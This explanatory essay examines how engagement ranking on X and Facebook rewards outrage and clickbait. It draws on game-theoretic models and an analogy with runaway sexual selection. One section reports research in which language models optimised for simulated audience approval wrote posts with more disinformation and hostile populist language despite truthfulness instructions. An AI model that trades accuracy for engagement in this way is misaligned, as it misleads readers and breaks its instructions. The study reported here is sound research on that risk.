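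Outrage could spread through a feed without anyone feeling angrier, because people adopt the norms they see there. Readers overestimate how angry their network is, conclude that anger is the normal way to talk, and write that way too. The next readers then see even more outrage. The experiments tested parts of this process separately but didn't follow it through several rounds.

### Competition between clickbait and quality

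Creators also have to outdo one another to reach an audience, which can change the whole pool of posts. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a game in which each creator makes one post and decides how much quality, q, and how much clickbait, c, to put into it. Clickbait here means any cheap trick that raises engagement but makes the post worse for the user, including offensive language. In one version of the model:

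- engagement = q + c
- value to the user = q − c/t + α
- cost to the creator = q + γc

The user's tolerance for clickbait is t, and α is the value of a post made with no effort. The cost of clickbait relative to quality is γ, which is less than 1. The platform excludes posts with a negative value to the user, who would refuse to look at them, and shows the one with the most engagement among the rest. The creator of that post earns 1 and the others earn nothing, but all of them bear their costs.

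Suppose there are two creators, with t = 1, α = 0 and γ = 0.25. The user accepts a post only if it has at least as much quality as clickbait. Raising engagement by two units costs 2 through quality alone, but 1.25 through one unit each of quality and clickbait. Creators therefore use as much clickbait as the quality of their post allows.

No fixed amount of clickbait and quality is stable, because a rival could add slightly more of both and win every time. In equilibrium, neither creator can gain by changing strategy alone. Each picks a level of clickbait at random, with every level from 0 to 0.8 equally likely, and matches it with the same amount of quality.

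| Clickbait | Quality | Engagement | Cost to the creator | Chance of winning | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 25% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 75% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.00 | 100% | 0 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that posts with more clickbait are never lower in quality in any equilibrium where all users have the same tolerance for clickbait and adding it takes some effort or money. In this model, a sensational headline isn't a sign of a poor article, because readers put up with such a headline only if the article is good. But users don't benefit from the extra quality, because creators add enough clickbait to cancel it out.

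Engagement ranking can even leave users worse off than random recommendations would. If α is 0.5 in the same example, random recommendations give creators no reason to put effort into quality or clickbait, and the user gets a value of 0.5 from every post. Under engagement ranking, the user gets about 0.003 on average.

Making clickbait harder to produce can lower the quality of posts. In the example with α at 0, the winning post has an average quality of 0.67 if clickbait takes no effort, but only 0.53 if γ is 0.25, because creators put effort into clickbait that could have gone into quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could therefore raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, so that creators waste less effort working out how to game them. This depends on users refusing any post that isn't worth their time. Kleinberg and colleagues' impulsive user would keep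 scrolling, so creators could add clickbait without the quality to offset it. Quality can also be very low when clickbait takes no effort if users differ a lot in how much clickbait they tolerate, since each creator then competes for only a small part of the audience.

To check the link between clickbait and quality, the researchers used data on 1,730 Twitter users from surveys by Milli and colleagues. They used the anger of a tweet's author as a measure of clickbait and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The correlation was weak but positive, at 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is poor evidence for the model because likes are a form of engagement, and angry tweets may get more of them whatever their quality.

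*Spiral of Silence* (2025) describes a model in which people post only if they expect the reactions to make it worthwhile. Likes encourage them, and dislikes discourage them by an amount that depends on how much each person minds them. Suppose a political post has a 20% chance of a like from each reader and a 30% chance of a dislike. Someone who minds a dislike half as much as they enjoy a like expects a small gain (0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05) and posts. Someone who minds a dislike as much as they enjoy a like expects a loss (0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10) and stays silent. If a ranker shows political posts to more opponents because opponents reply, sensitive people will stop posting first. The paper also considers people who enjoy negative reactions, who would post more.

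### Ragebait for revenue on X

Paying creators strengthens these incentives, and X is a well-documented recent case. Social Media Today explained in April 2026 that X based payouts on how many times verified users, who pay for a subscription, saw a creator's posts. Techpoint Africa's *Nigerian creators are turning to rage-bait to cash in on X* describes a wave of engagement farming in Nigeria after the programme began. To qualify, creators needed millions of views from verified users, which gave people with small audiences a strong reason to provoke strangers.

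Earlier in the year, according to PPC Land, X had stopped counting replies and other engagement toward payouts and begun counting only views by subscribers in their home feeds. Creators were no longer paid directly for starting arguments, but X's ranker still gave replies extra weight, so a post that provoked them could earn more by gaining more views.

In *One of X's most notorious ragebaiters*, Roytburg (2026) interviewed Robby Lefkowitz, who had made $80,000 from posting on X, typically between $3,000 and $10,000 a month. Lefkowitz stood by about 80% of his posts and said the rest were more provocative, meant to "get the people going". If that is accurate, most of his ragebait was sincere. A creator can respond to the reward by choosing which of their real opinions to post, without inventing any.

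X also paid creators for low-effort bait. In April 2026 its head of product, Nikita Bier, said that stolen reposts and clickbait had crowded out real creators and held back new ones. This is the company's own account, but it matches the worry that creators who make what is rewarded will displace the others. EMARKETER's *X cuts aggregator payouts to curb spam and reward original creators* reports that X reduced payouts to accounts that mostly repost other people's material to 60% of their previous level, with another 20% cut to follow. Bier also promised a permanent deduction for accounts that put "BREAKING" on every post.

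X's payout cuts reduced income but not reach, so these posts could still crowd out others. An account that copies posts at almost no cost can still profit on 60% of its former pay. TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026) argued that X was now penalising behaviour that its own payment rules had made rational.

In July X went further and used its AI model Grok to find accounts that solicited engagement and remove them from the programme, according to Hutchinson's *X updates its engagement bait detection* (2026). The next month, X announced that it would replace the programme. MediaPost's *X To Replace Its Revenue-Sharing Program To Prioritize Original Content* (2026) describes the replacement as a way to reward original posts, and Mercante's *X creates a new revenue model for creators* (2026) reports that X wanted creators of high-quality content.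 Judging originality and quality is harder than counting views. If X relies on software to judge them, creators will have a new proxy to satisfy, as they did when YouTube replaced clicks with watch time.

These reports give good evidence that some people made ragebait for money and that X saw its own payments as part of the problem. They don't compare the amount of ragebait before and after each change, so they can't show how much of it the payments caused. Creators can also adapt without being paid, as political parties did when they changed their posts to win attention after Facebook's 2018 ranking change.

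### Posts tuned by AI models

Someone who posts once a day gets feedback once a day and, according to the 2021 Twitter study, adjusts only slightly. A language model can write many versions of a post, have other models judge them, and train on the results before anything is published. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how this training affects a model's writing.

Researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote two posts for each of 1,024 articles. Twenty fictional people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, then each commented on the two posts and picked a favourite. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate only the post that most of this simulated audience preferred. This is a fast version of what happens when creators copy whatever succeeds. The other method,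 text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of the posts.

El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new articles. They used another model, GPT-4o, to look for disinformation, meaning claims the article didn't support, and for encouragement of harmful behaviour. The table gives the results for text feedback. An untrained model competing against itself would win 50% of the time.

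| Model | Wins against its untrained version | Posts with disinformation, before → after | Posts encouraging harm, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

The paper's abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, but this figure is for Qwen alone, which went from about 17 such posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's disinformation fell by 29%, although its posts also became more popular with the audience. Some of the errors were minor. For example, one article reported that a bombing in Quetta had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote 80.

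The researchers also trained the models to write sales pitches and election messages. Across all three tasks, harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The election results are the most relevant to outrage. Populist language, which sets ordinary people against a supposed enemy, rose from 26.7% to 29.9% of Qwen's messages and from 23.0% to 25.0% of Llama's under text feedback. In one example, the description of a candidate changed from "defender of our Constitution" to an opponent of the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. Nobody had asked for more hostile messages, but the audience preferred them often enough for the model to learn the pattern.

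El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This suggests that what a model learns from a simulated audience can carry over to humans. It doesn't establish that people would prefer the trained models' social media posts, or that false claims made posts more appealing.

On real platforms, AI-written posts are already common enough to affect the rules for creators. EMARKETER mentions a surge of low-quality AI content across social media, and Pavithran, in *New rules revealed*, reports that X's new payment programme has stricter rules on AI. Tuning these posts to audience reactions would shorten the feedback loop, but neither report measures how many are tuned this way. Untuned, mass-produced posts would add to the pool of candidates, and the ranker would still have to select among them.

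A simulated audience also leaves out much of what happens in a feed. Its members had to choose one of two posts, so they couldn't scroll past both or reply angrily to the one they liked less. El and Zou's "engagement" is therefore closer to a preference than to the mixture of approval and anger that X's ranker rewards, and it may understate the advantage of ragebait. All 20 members were the same model with different descriptions, so they probably shared tastes and blind spots that a real crowd wouldn't. El and Zou got similar results when they described the audience by demographic group instead, but they still used the same model for every member. The audience also had no memory from one article to the next. Real followers might tire of an account that always sounds alarmed, or stop trusting it after catching a false claim, but training a model on single choices leaves out both reactions.

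## How far does the comparison with runaway sexual selection hold?

A ranker learns which posts get reactions, and creators learn which posts it ranks highly. In animals, mating preferences and the ornaments they favour, such as the peacock's tail, evolve together in a similar way. The best-known account of this is Fisherian runaway, in which a trait and the preference for it increase together because each reinforces the other. Biologists have a detailed theory of when runaway should happen and have looked for it in real animals, so their theory can be compared with a feed that drifts toward outrage.

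### Fisher's argument

Charles Darwin proposed that extravagant male ornaments evolved because females chose the males that had them. This left open why females would prefer a tail that makes a male easier to catch. Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, suggested an answer in 1915 and developed it in 1930.

Suppose that males with slightly longer tail feathers tend to be healthier. Hens that prefer them have healthier chicks, so the preference spreads. Once many hens share it, long-tailed males also get more mates. A hen who picks such a male tends to have long-tailed sons, who attract mates, and daughters who share her preference. The preference then spreads because it is inherited along with long tails. Tails can keep growing past the length that is best for survival, as long as the extra matings outweigh the extra deaths.

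Fisher reasoned that without any check, tails would lengthen exponentially, at a speed proportional to the growth so far. But he expected a check to arrive soon. Long-tailed males might die so often that their advantage in mating disappeared, or so few might survive to the breeding season that hens had little choice of mate. He thought most living species had reached a standstill long ago, after a short burst of change.

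### When runaway happens

Fisher argued mostly in words. *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection* (Mead and Arnold, 2004) says that theorists couldn't verify the runaway until Russell Lande modelled it in 1981. Lande assumed that many genes affect both the ornament and the preference. In 1982 Mark Kirkpatrick analysed a simpler case with one gene for each. *Geography, assortative mating, and the effects of sexual selection on speciation* explains that both found that mate choice statistically links the ornament and the preference. Choosy females mate with ornamented males, and their offspring carry genes for both, so selection for the ornament also increases the preference.

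Both models also have a line of equilibria instead of a single one. However harmful an ornament is, some strength of preference would exactly offset the harm, and evolution can stop at any of these combinations. Lande and Arnold (1985), in *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism*, concluded that females needn't evolve to choose mates with the best genes, contrary to what many biologists had supposed. Only Lande's model can produce runaway selection, though. Mead and Arnold point out that models with one gene for each characteristic can't.

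A linear version of Lande's model shows what decides between settling and running away. Let z be the average ornament, measured from the size that is best for survival, and y the average preference for it. Selection on the ornament is b:

b = a × y − c × z

Here a is how strongly the preference affects a male's number of mates, and c is how much a larger ornament reduces his survival. Each generation then changes both averages:

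- change in z = G × b/2
- change in y = B × b/2

G measures the inherited variation in the ornament, and B measures how strongly the genes for ornament and preference occur together. The factors of one half appear because each trait shows in only one sex. Lande assumed that a female has the same number of offspring whichever male she picks, so the preference changes only through its link with the ornament.

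Putting the two changes into the formula for b gives

next generation's b = b × [1 + (aB − cG)/2]

Selection grows if B/G is greater than c/a and dies out if it is smaller. With a = 1, G = 1 and B = 0.5, the threshold is c = 0.5. Both cases in the table start with no ornament and a preference of 1.

| Generation | z (c = 0.8) | y (c = 0.8) | b (c = 0.8) | z (c = 0.3) | y (c = 0.3) | b (c = 0.3) |
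|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 2.68 | 2.34 | 0.20 | 7.97 | 4.98 | 2.59 |
| 20 | 3.20 | 2.60 | 0.04 | 28.6 | 15.3 | 6.73 |
| Eventually | 3.33 | 2.67 | 0 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

When c is 0.8, selection shrinks by 15% per generation and the ornament settles. When c is 0.3, selection grows by 10% per generation and never stops. A population that starts with a preference of 2 and c at 0.8 settles at an ornament of 6.67, twice as large. Two populations under identical conditions can therefore settle at different levels because their original preferences differed.

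Nothing in the linear model can halt a runaway once it starts, because the ornament's harm to survival rises only in proportion to its size. Lande and Arnold expected the harm in real populations to rise more steeply at the extremes and stop the runaway. If it didn't, the average male would become less and less able to survive, and the population could die out.

*Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* derives a similar result without female choice. In that model, males use signals to threaten rivals, and the rivals' aggression depends on whose signal is larger. Signals can then escalate as ornaments do in Lande's model. Arguments between political opponents may resemble such contests more than courtship, since each side answers the other's provocation whether or not an audience enjoys the exchange.

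### What costly choice does to runaway

Choosing a mate takes time, and a female who inspects many males may meet a predator or miss the breeding season. Lande's original model leaves this out. Suppose the average preference also shrinks by 1% each generation because choosy females have slightly fewer young. With c at 0.8, the ornament still grows at first, to about 2.5 after 14 generations, but then shrinks to about 0.2 by generation 100. Instead of a line of equilibria, the model now has only one, with no ornament and no preference.

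When c is 0.3, the same 1% cost only slows the runaway, from 10% growth per generation to about 7%. Stopping it takes a loss of roughly 12% per generation. A small cost of choice can therefore eliminate settled exaggeration without stopping the runaway kind.

Biologists have disagreed about how much costs matter in general. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* cites theoretical work in which even small costs easily cause runaway to decline, but adds that a preference for ornaments may offset its costs if it helps a butterfly find a mate of the right species and sex. Mead and Arnold report that early results of this kind reduced interest in runaway models, but that later models still produced runaway and other kinds of exaggeration when choice was costly, including endless cycles in which ornaments grow and shrink.

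The fitness that females lose by being choosy can also change which trait they prefer. *Which cues are sexy?* models females that can attend to a trait that affects survival, a neutral trait, or both. When choosiness greatly reduces their fitness, selection favours attention to the trait that affects survival.

### The evidence in animals

Runaway happens readily in simulations that leave out harm to survival or reproduction. In *Evolution of female multiple mating*, preferences and displays increased together in every run until they reached a limit set by the software. But simulations don't always produce the link between genes that Lande's condition requires. *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* calculated the condition from generation 100 to generation 10,000 of each run, and under one kind of preference no run met it. Mead and Arnold suspected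 that stable outcomes are more common in nature, because they need less extreme genetic values.

In real animals, the link between preference and trait often exists but seems weak. Roff (2025), in *The evolution of preferred male traits, female preference and the G matrix*, cites a review of 43 studies, 63% of which found an association, and a reported range of only 0.049 to 0.207 for its size. *Genetic Variation and Covariation in Male Attractiveness and Female Mating Preferences* found that in one fruit fly species, families with attractive males also had choosy females. In a related species, *Genotype-by-Environment Interactions for Female Mate Choice of Male Cuticular Hydrocarbons* found associations that were consistently positive but never statistically significant.

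Roff also tested whether preference changes a trait as the theory predicts. Each female cricket could visit two singing males. In some lines Roff mated her with the one she preferred, and in others with a male picked at random. Females preferred males that spent more time calling, so calling time should have risen in the lines where they mated with the male they preferred. After 11 generations it hadn't changed, although volume, chirp rate and other features of the song had. Simulations suggested that selection on these other features had cancelled the direct effect on calling time.

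Female preference did weaken in the lines with random mating, as predicted. If the association between preference and trait comes only from choosy females mating with attractive males, random mating should also halve it each generation, leaving about a thousandth after ten generations. But the association didn't fall significantly more in the random lines than in the others, so Roff concluded that some genes probably affect both the preference and the trait directly.

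Even the peacock is a disputed example of runaway sexual selection. *Explaining sex*, a sceptical review, describes a study that found no sign that peahens preferred males with more elaborate trains. According to that study, research in the United Kingdom generally supported such a preference and research elsewhere didn't. *Beauty beacon* (2023) reports that biologists still disagree about whether a preference can evolve if its only benefit is attractive sons. Runaway selection is mathematically possible, but biologists have better evidence for its components than for the whole process in any one species.

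### Runaway without genes

Feeds have no genes, but a runaway process doesn't strictly need them. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson modelled a cultural version. People often copy somebody they admire, and they judge whom to admire by some visible sign of success. They may then adopt both the sign and the standard for judging it. Boyd and Richerson applied this to the Pacific island of Pohnpei, where men competed for prestige by growing yams so large that it took several people to carry one. A young man who admires a neighbour's large yams learns to grow them and to think highly of men who do. The next learner meets more large yams and more people who are impressed by them.

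Like inheritance in Fisher's argument, this copying causes the trait and the preference to occur in the same people. A new creator who imitates a popular political account may likewise pick up both its angry style and its idea of a good post. The experiments on outrage and social learning are consistent with creators picking up the style, because participants who had read an outraged feed favoured outraged posts before they had received any likes.

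People also copy posts without anyone's standards changing. *Evolution in social media*, a chapter in the online textbook *Social Media, Ethics, and Automation*, compares posts to organisms because people copy them, alter them and pass the alterations on. But someone who shares an infuriating post to mock it reproduces the trait but not the preference for it. Acerbi (2026), in *The cultural ecology of social media*, argues that people share things to manage their reputations and build coalitions, and that the spread of the content is often a by-product. If so, a post's success is weaker evidence of shared taste than Boyd and Richerson's model would suggest.

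### Translating the model into a feed

Recent work treats ranking as part of cultural evolution in a broad sense. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes recommender systems as cultural gatekeepers that affect which traits become common and which fade. Epstein and colleagues, in a passage that 404 Media quotes, write that ranking for engagement creates "runaway feedback loops of increasing value misalignment". Here "runaway" means self-reinforcing and doesn't imply Fisher's mechanism. The term-by-term translation below is an interpretation, not an established theory.

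| Term | In animals | In a feed |
|---|---|---|
| z | Size of the ornament | How outraged the average post is |
| y | Females' preference for it | Extra reach the ranker has learned to give outrage |
| a | Effect of preference on mating | Effect of reach on what creators post next |
| c | Deaths caused by the ornament | Losses caused by outrage, as users leave or advertisers object |
| G | Inherited variation in the ornament | Variation in outrage that creators can copy |
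| B | Genetic link between ornament and preference | How much the learned reward rises when outraged posts succeed |

This explains how exaggeration can continue after it has stopped being useful. In the runaway case above, the ornament's survival penalty (c × z) rises from zero to 8.6 by generation 20, while the total selection in its favour rises from 1 to 6.7. The ornament predicts a male's success better than before, but only because females prefer it. Similarly, replies might once have been a decent sign that a post was interesting. If the ranker rewards replies and creators write to get them, replies could keep predicting which posts succeed after they have stopped indicating which are worth reading. A creator who sees this and writes calmer posts would still lose reach, just as a hen that chose a less ornamented male would have sons that attract fewer mates.

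Evolution can also go wrong because of noise. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025) considers animals whose success depends partly on chance. Moderately strong selection preserves the best genes, but very strong selection favours lucky individuals. The paper compares this to Goodhart's law, and a feed that shows only the highest-scoring post out of thousands is similar. Runaway selection does not need noise, so the exaggeration would continue even if hens measured every tail perfectly and a ranker predicted every reply perfectly.

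Feeds are less likely than animals to run out of variation, which *Beauty beacon* notes the runaway process needs in order to continue. If every hen picks the male with the longest tail, males may become so alike that the choice no longer matters, and biologists still debate what prevents this. On a feed, new events and new creators supply more variation every day.

The cost, c, seems low for engagement ranking as a whole. *Ranking by Engagement*, from the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, reports that experiments consistently find that feeds ranked by engagement keep more users in the long run than chronological feeds. Those experiments don't show that outrage in particular keeps users, and the trials that hid toxic posts gave mixed results on this. Costs to creators may not restrain outrage either. A researcher who interviewed creators told De Witte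 (2025) that chasing views had exhausted many of them, but that equally inflammatory newcomers had replaced them by the time they moved on.

Summer and Pal (2026) present an evolutionary model of ragebait in *The Worst Place to Stand*, an independent draft. They haven't calibrated the model to any platform. Creators switch to ragebait when it rewards them more than quality content, and audiences tire of ragebait. The parameter r sets how much engagement depends on the outrage people can still feel rather than on conformity. In three cases where the platform multiplies engagement by 1.25 and only r varies from the draft's other values, the results differ. When r is 1, fatigue limits ragebait, which levels off at 75% of creators. When r is 0.5, all creators end up making ragebait. When r is 0.2, either kind of content can take over, depending on which is more common at the start.

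Summer and Pal conclude that a platform that partly tracks users' satisfaction does worse than one that ignores it. But r in their equations ties engagement to remaining outrage rather than to satisfaction, so the model gives little support for that conclusion. The model also isn't Fisherian, because the platform's amplification stays fixed and so no preference evolves along with the ragebait.

### Does anything link the post to the preference?

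B, the link between trait and preference, is the hardest term to find in a feed. A hen's choice creates this link automatically, because her chicks inherit both their father's tail and her taste for it. Nothing in a ranker does the same. If users reply to 3% of infuriating posts, the best prediction of the reply rate is 3% whether such posts make up a tenth of the feed or half of it. Showing more of them gives the ranker more examples but no reason to predict a higher rate. B would then be zero, and Lande's condition couldn't hold at any positive cost.

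Something else has to raise the reward for outrage as it spreads. The research on position bias showed that posts get more reactions when they are placed higher, but the ranker can correct for that. Exposure could also change how people respond. In research described in a UC Davis article, people in a negative mood more strongly preferred negative film summaries. According to the article, upsetting posts could likewise increase people's appetite for more, at least up to a point. A runaway would need this kind of effect, but choosing film summaries is very different from replying to strangers.

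People leaving could have a similar effect. Suppose that 500 users reply to 4% of the infuriating posts they see and another 500 reply to 1%, for an average of 2.5%. If 200 of the less responsive users get fed up and quit, the average among those who remain rises to about 2.9%. Creators now see a higher reply rate on infuriating posts even though nobody's taste has changed, and a ranker that relies on averages would learn to favour those posts more. A user who leaves adds to B as well as to c. Personalized predictions would reduce the effect on the ranker. A company that watched totals would also notice a problem, because a post shown to everyone would now get 23 replies instead of 25.

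These links are plausible, but nobody has measured B for a feed. One sign of runaway would be a reward for outrage that keeps growing, but the estimates of how much each moral-emotional word increases sharing don't show this. The later estimate was lower than the first, although the two samples differ too much to establish a trend.

### Engineers can change the preference

A platform can change the weight of a reply in an afternoon, which no one can do with a species' mating preference. In the settled case above, with the ornament at 3.33, suppose something sets the preference to zero. Selection now favours smaller ornaments and, because of the genetic link, also pulls the preference below zero. The model ends up with an ornament of −5.56, well below the best size for survival, and females that prefer smaller ornaments. There is no reason to expect a feed to do this. If X cut the reply weight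 to zero, creators would lose one reason to provoke people, but the ranker wouldn't start favouring unusually bland posts.

Companies also choose between rankers, which affects the comparison even when nobody sets out to reduce outrage. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* notes that people select among algorithms while algorithms select among cultural traits. *Ranking by engagement* (2023), the essay from which the Integrity Institute took its excerpt, says that company leaders care most about long-run retention and would generally give up a lot of engagement to improve retention. A ranker that drove users away by favoring outrage would therefore lose to another version in a company's tests.

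Biologists would call selecting for retention direct selection on the preference. Lande and Arnold showed that such selection replaces the line of equilibria with a single point, where the preference is the best one for whatever is selecting it, though that point can still be unstable. But if companies select effectively for retention and a feed they control stays full of angry posts, the likelier explanation is that anger helps retention or that tests fail to detect the harm, and Fisher's process would not be needed to explain it.

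### Why outrage and not something else?

Runaway doesn't favour one direction over the other. If the worked example starts with a preference of −1 instead of 1, every number in the table changes sign, and the population evolves toward tiny ornaments just as fast. The model applies equally well to songs, scents and colours. Lande and Arnold noted that small initial differences between populations can quickly become large, which would help explain why closely related species often differ most in the ornaments of adult males.

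If the same process controlled feeds, platforms should have drifted in different directions, one toward outrage and others toward kittens or chess. Platforms do differ in some ways, as the bedtime campaign on the Chinese video platform showed. But many studies find that moral and emotional language increases sharing, and Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that an engagement-based algorithm amplified such content on Bluesky too. Because the same result keeps appearing, people were probably inclined toward such content from the start.

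According to the theory of sensory bias, females already respond to certain features for reasons unrelated to mating, and males evolve to exploit the response. Female guppies, for example, may favour orange males because orange fruit is good to eat. *Inferred Attractiveness* (2023) lists this theory alongside runaway selection and the theory that ornaments advertise good genes. It also suggests that females may work out what is attractive by watching which males other females choose. A ranker's learning resembles this process more than it resembles genetic inheritance, because a ranker also infers what people want from earlier choices.

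For outrage, the obvious candidate for the role of mate preference is the attention people pay to moral and emotional information. People have good reason to notice when someone in their group has done wrong. An article in Scientific American calls it "functional misalignment" when algorithms exploit the way people learn from each other.

A bias of this kind can exaggerate a trait without any runaway. In the linear model, suppose the preference is fixed at 1, so that B is zero. With c at 0.8, the ornament grows to 1.25 and stops. With B at 0.5, it reaches 3.33. Milli and colleagues found that a ranked feed is angrier than a chronological one, but this finding can't distinguish the two cases, because the ranked feed would be angrier in both. The preference grows along with the trait only in the second case.

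On present evidence, sensory bias is the better comparison for why feeds favour outrage in particular. Fisher's process could still add to the effect, most plausibly through people who copy successful creators and their standards. *Darwin Versus Wallace* describes a proposal to use the Lande–Kirkpatrick model as a null model, so that biologists wouldn't assume an ornament signals quality without evidence. The same caution applies to feeds even if the runaway comparison fails, since a post can be popular because the system has come to reward posts like it.

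## What happened when Facebook and X changed what they rewarded?

If people already tend to react to outrage, the amount of it in a feed should depend on which reactions the platform counts and how much weight it gives them. Facebook and X have both changed what they reward, then changed it again after complaints about angry content. The evidence on Facebook comes mostly from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, copied and that news organisations reported on in 2021. X has published code, but the main claim about what its changes achieved comes from a former executive's social media post.

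### Facebook's points system

In 2016 Facebook added emoji reactions, including "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry", to its like button. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported from the documents that the ranking algorithm treated each reaction as worth five likes from 2017. Facebook reasoned that a reaction showed a post had made a stronger impression, because choosing an emoji took an extra step (Nieman Lab, 2021). According to a news report carried by Canal Meio, all five emojis had the same weight whatever the user meant by them. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that people could use reactions to show dislike. An angry reaction meant as an objection therefore promoted a post five times as strongly as a like.

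In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". Zuckerberg said the aim was to bring people closer to friends and family, and he expected them to spend less time on Facebook as a result. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published the internal points system, in which a like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30.

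The table applies these points to the holiday photo and the infuriating political post from the earlier example. It uses the same invented probabilities of likes and replies, treats every reply as a substantial comment, and adds a 2% chance of an angry reaction to the political post.

| Predicted action | Points | Friendly post: probability | Contribution | Infuriating post: probability | Contribution |
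|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Angry reaction | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Comment | 30 | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| **Score** | | | **0.25** | | **1.02** |

The political post scores about four times as high, and nearly 90% of its score comes from comments. Facebook also multiplied the points according to whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers. That would help a friend's photo, but in this example the photo would need a multiplier of about four to match the political post's score.

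Facebook chose the weights quickly. Staff put together the first version in just over a month, according to an internal note from 21 December 2017 reported by CNN. The note includes the question of how they could use "rigorous research and science" to weigh a like against a comment in so little time. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that a significant amount of internal and external research had led to the change, and that the company had tested several versions before launch. Both accounts may be accurate, because research can suggest that conversations with friends are good for people without establishing whether a comment should be worth 30 likes or three.

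### Warnings from staff and complaints from parties

Some Facebook researchers soon suspected a problem with the extra weight for reactions. According to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, one employee warned that the weighting could put more "controversial than agreeable" content in people's feeds and inadvertently let in more spam, abuse and clickbait.

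Nieman Lab also describes a 2019 report on the effects of the 2018 change, which found a rise in articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns. The angry reaction dominated many pages, and Fox News drew nearly twice as many angry reactions as any other publisher. These counts don't isolate the effect of the ranking change from that of the news at the time or of publishers' decisions about what to cover.

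Political parties explained more directly why they had changed their posts. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote an internal report based partly on conversations with parties in Europe. According to the Wall Street Journal, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, explicitly because of the new algorithm. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes a Facebook researcher as saying that parties in Spain had "learnt that harsh attacks on their opponents net the highest engagement", and mentions similar tactics in Taiwan and India.

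The people who made these statements had something to gain from blaming Facebook, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own output. But admitting to a largely negative campaign doesn't flatter a party, and the team itself gave the algorithm as its reason. The shift is also much larger than Brady and colleagues found among ordinary Twitter users, who expressed only 2–3% more outrage the day after feedback on their outrage doubled. A party has paid staff who watch its figures and can change its whole output in a few weeks, so professional creators may adapt to a ranking change far more than the average user does.

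### The angry reaction goes to zero

Facebook's researchers later found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain material the company was trying to reduce: low-quality political news, toxic political content, or misinformation about politics or health, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. Facebook lowered the weight of the angry reaction, then set it to zero in September 2020. It made "love" and "sad" worth two likes each, according to Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'*.

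Lowering the weight limited the spread of the problematic content. When it reached zero, the company's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, Merrill and Oremus reported. Overall engagement with Facebook didn't change, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blogger's summary of their article. This is the best evidence from either company that a weight affects what people see, because Facebook changed the weight and measured the result. But the reports don't include how much misinformation and violence fell or how the company measured the drop, and neither kind of content is the same as outrage.

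It isn't surprising that engagement held steady, because the angry face was the least used reaction and Facebook had already reduced its weight before setting it to zero. In the worked example, giving the angry reaction no weight only lowers the political post's score from 1.02 to 0.92, because the comments still count. The photo would overtake it only if the weight of a comment also fell from 30 to about three. People angry enough to press an emoji are often angry enough to comment, so a platform that stops rewarding angry reactions can still reward anger through comments.

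The magazine Reason objected that coverage of the leak had overemphasized anger, since Facebook also weighted "love" reactions above likes. This is a fair criticism of any suggestion that Facebook set out to promote anger. But giving both reactions the same extra weight can still favor anger, because a political party may find it easier to make people angry at its opponents than to make them love its policies.

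Facebook also changed how it treated sharing. Its ranker used the viewer's own predicted reactions and also boosted posts that it predicted long chains of people would reshare. Internal researchers had found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. According to the Wall Street Journal, early tests showed that weakening this boost for political and health content reduced the spread of false material, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was unwilling, according to an internal memo, to extend it to other subjects if that meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions, the same measure that had caused the trouble.

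Some of Facebook's other weights were far larger than those for reactions. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that the company weighted live video up to 600 times as heavily as other posts, and cut the maximum to 60 after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Scores also had no upper limit, so penalties did little to posts with extremely high scores. A post that scores a hundred times higher than its rivals still ranks first after a penalty halves its score.

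### Facebook's reply

Facebook defended the 2018 change after the leaks. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri, quoted in the report that Canal Meio carried, said the goal was to improve people's experience. The spokeswoman who talked to CNN denied that it had been a "sea change", because the feed had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. But a feed can use the same actions before and after a change and still order posts very differently if a comment starts to count as much as 30 likes.

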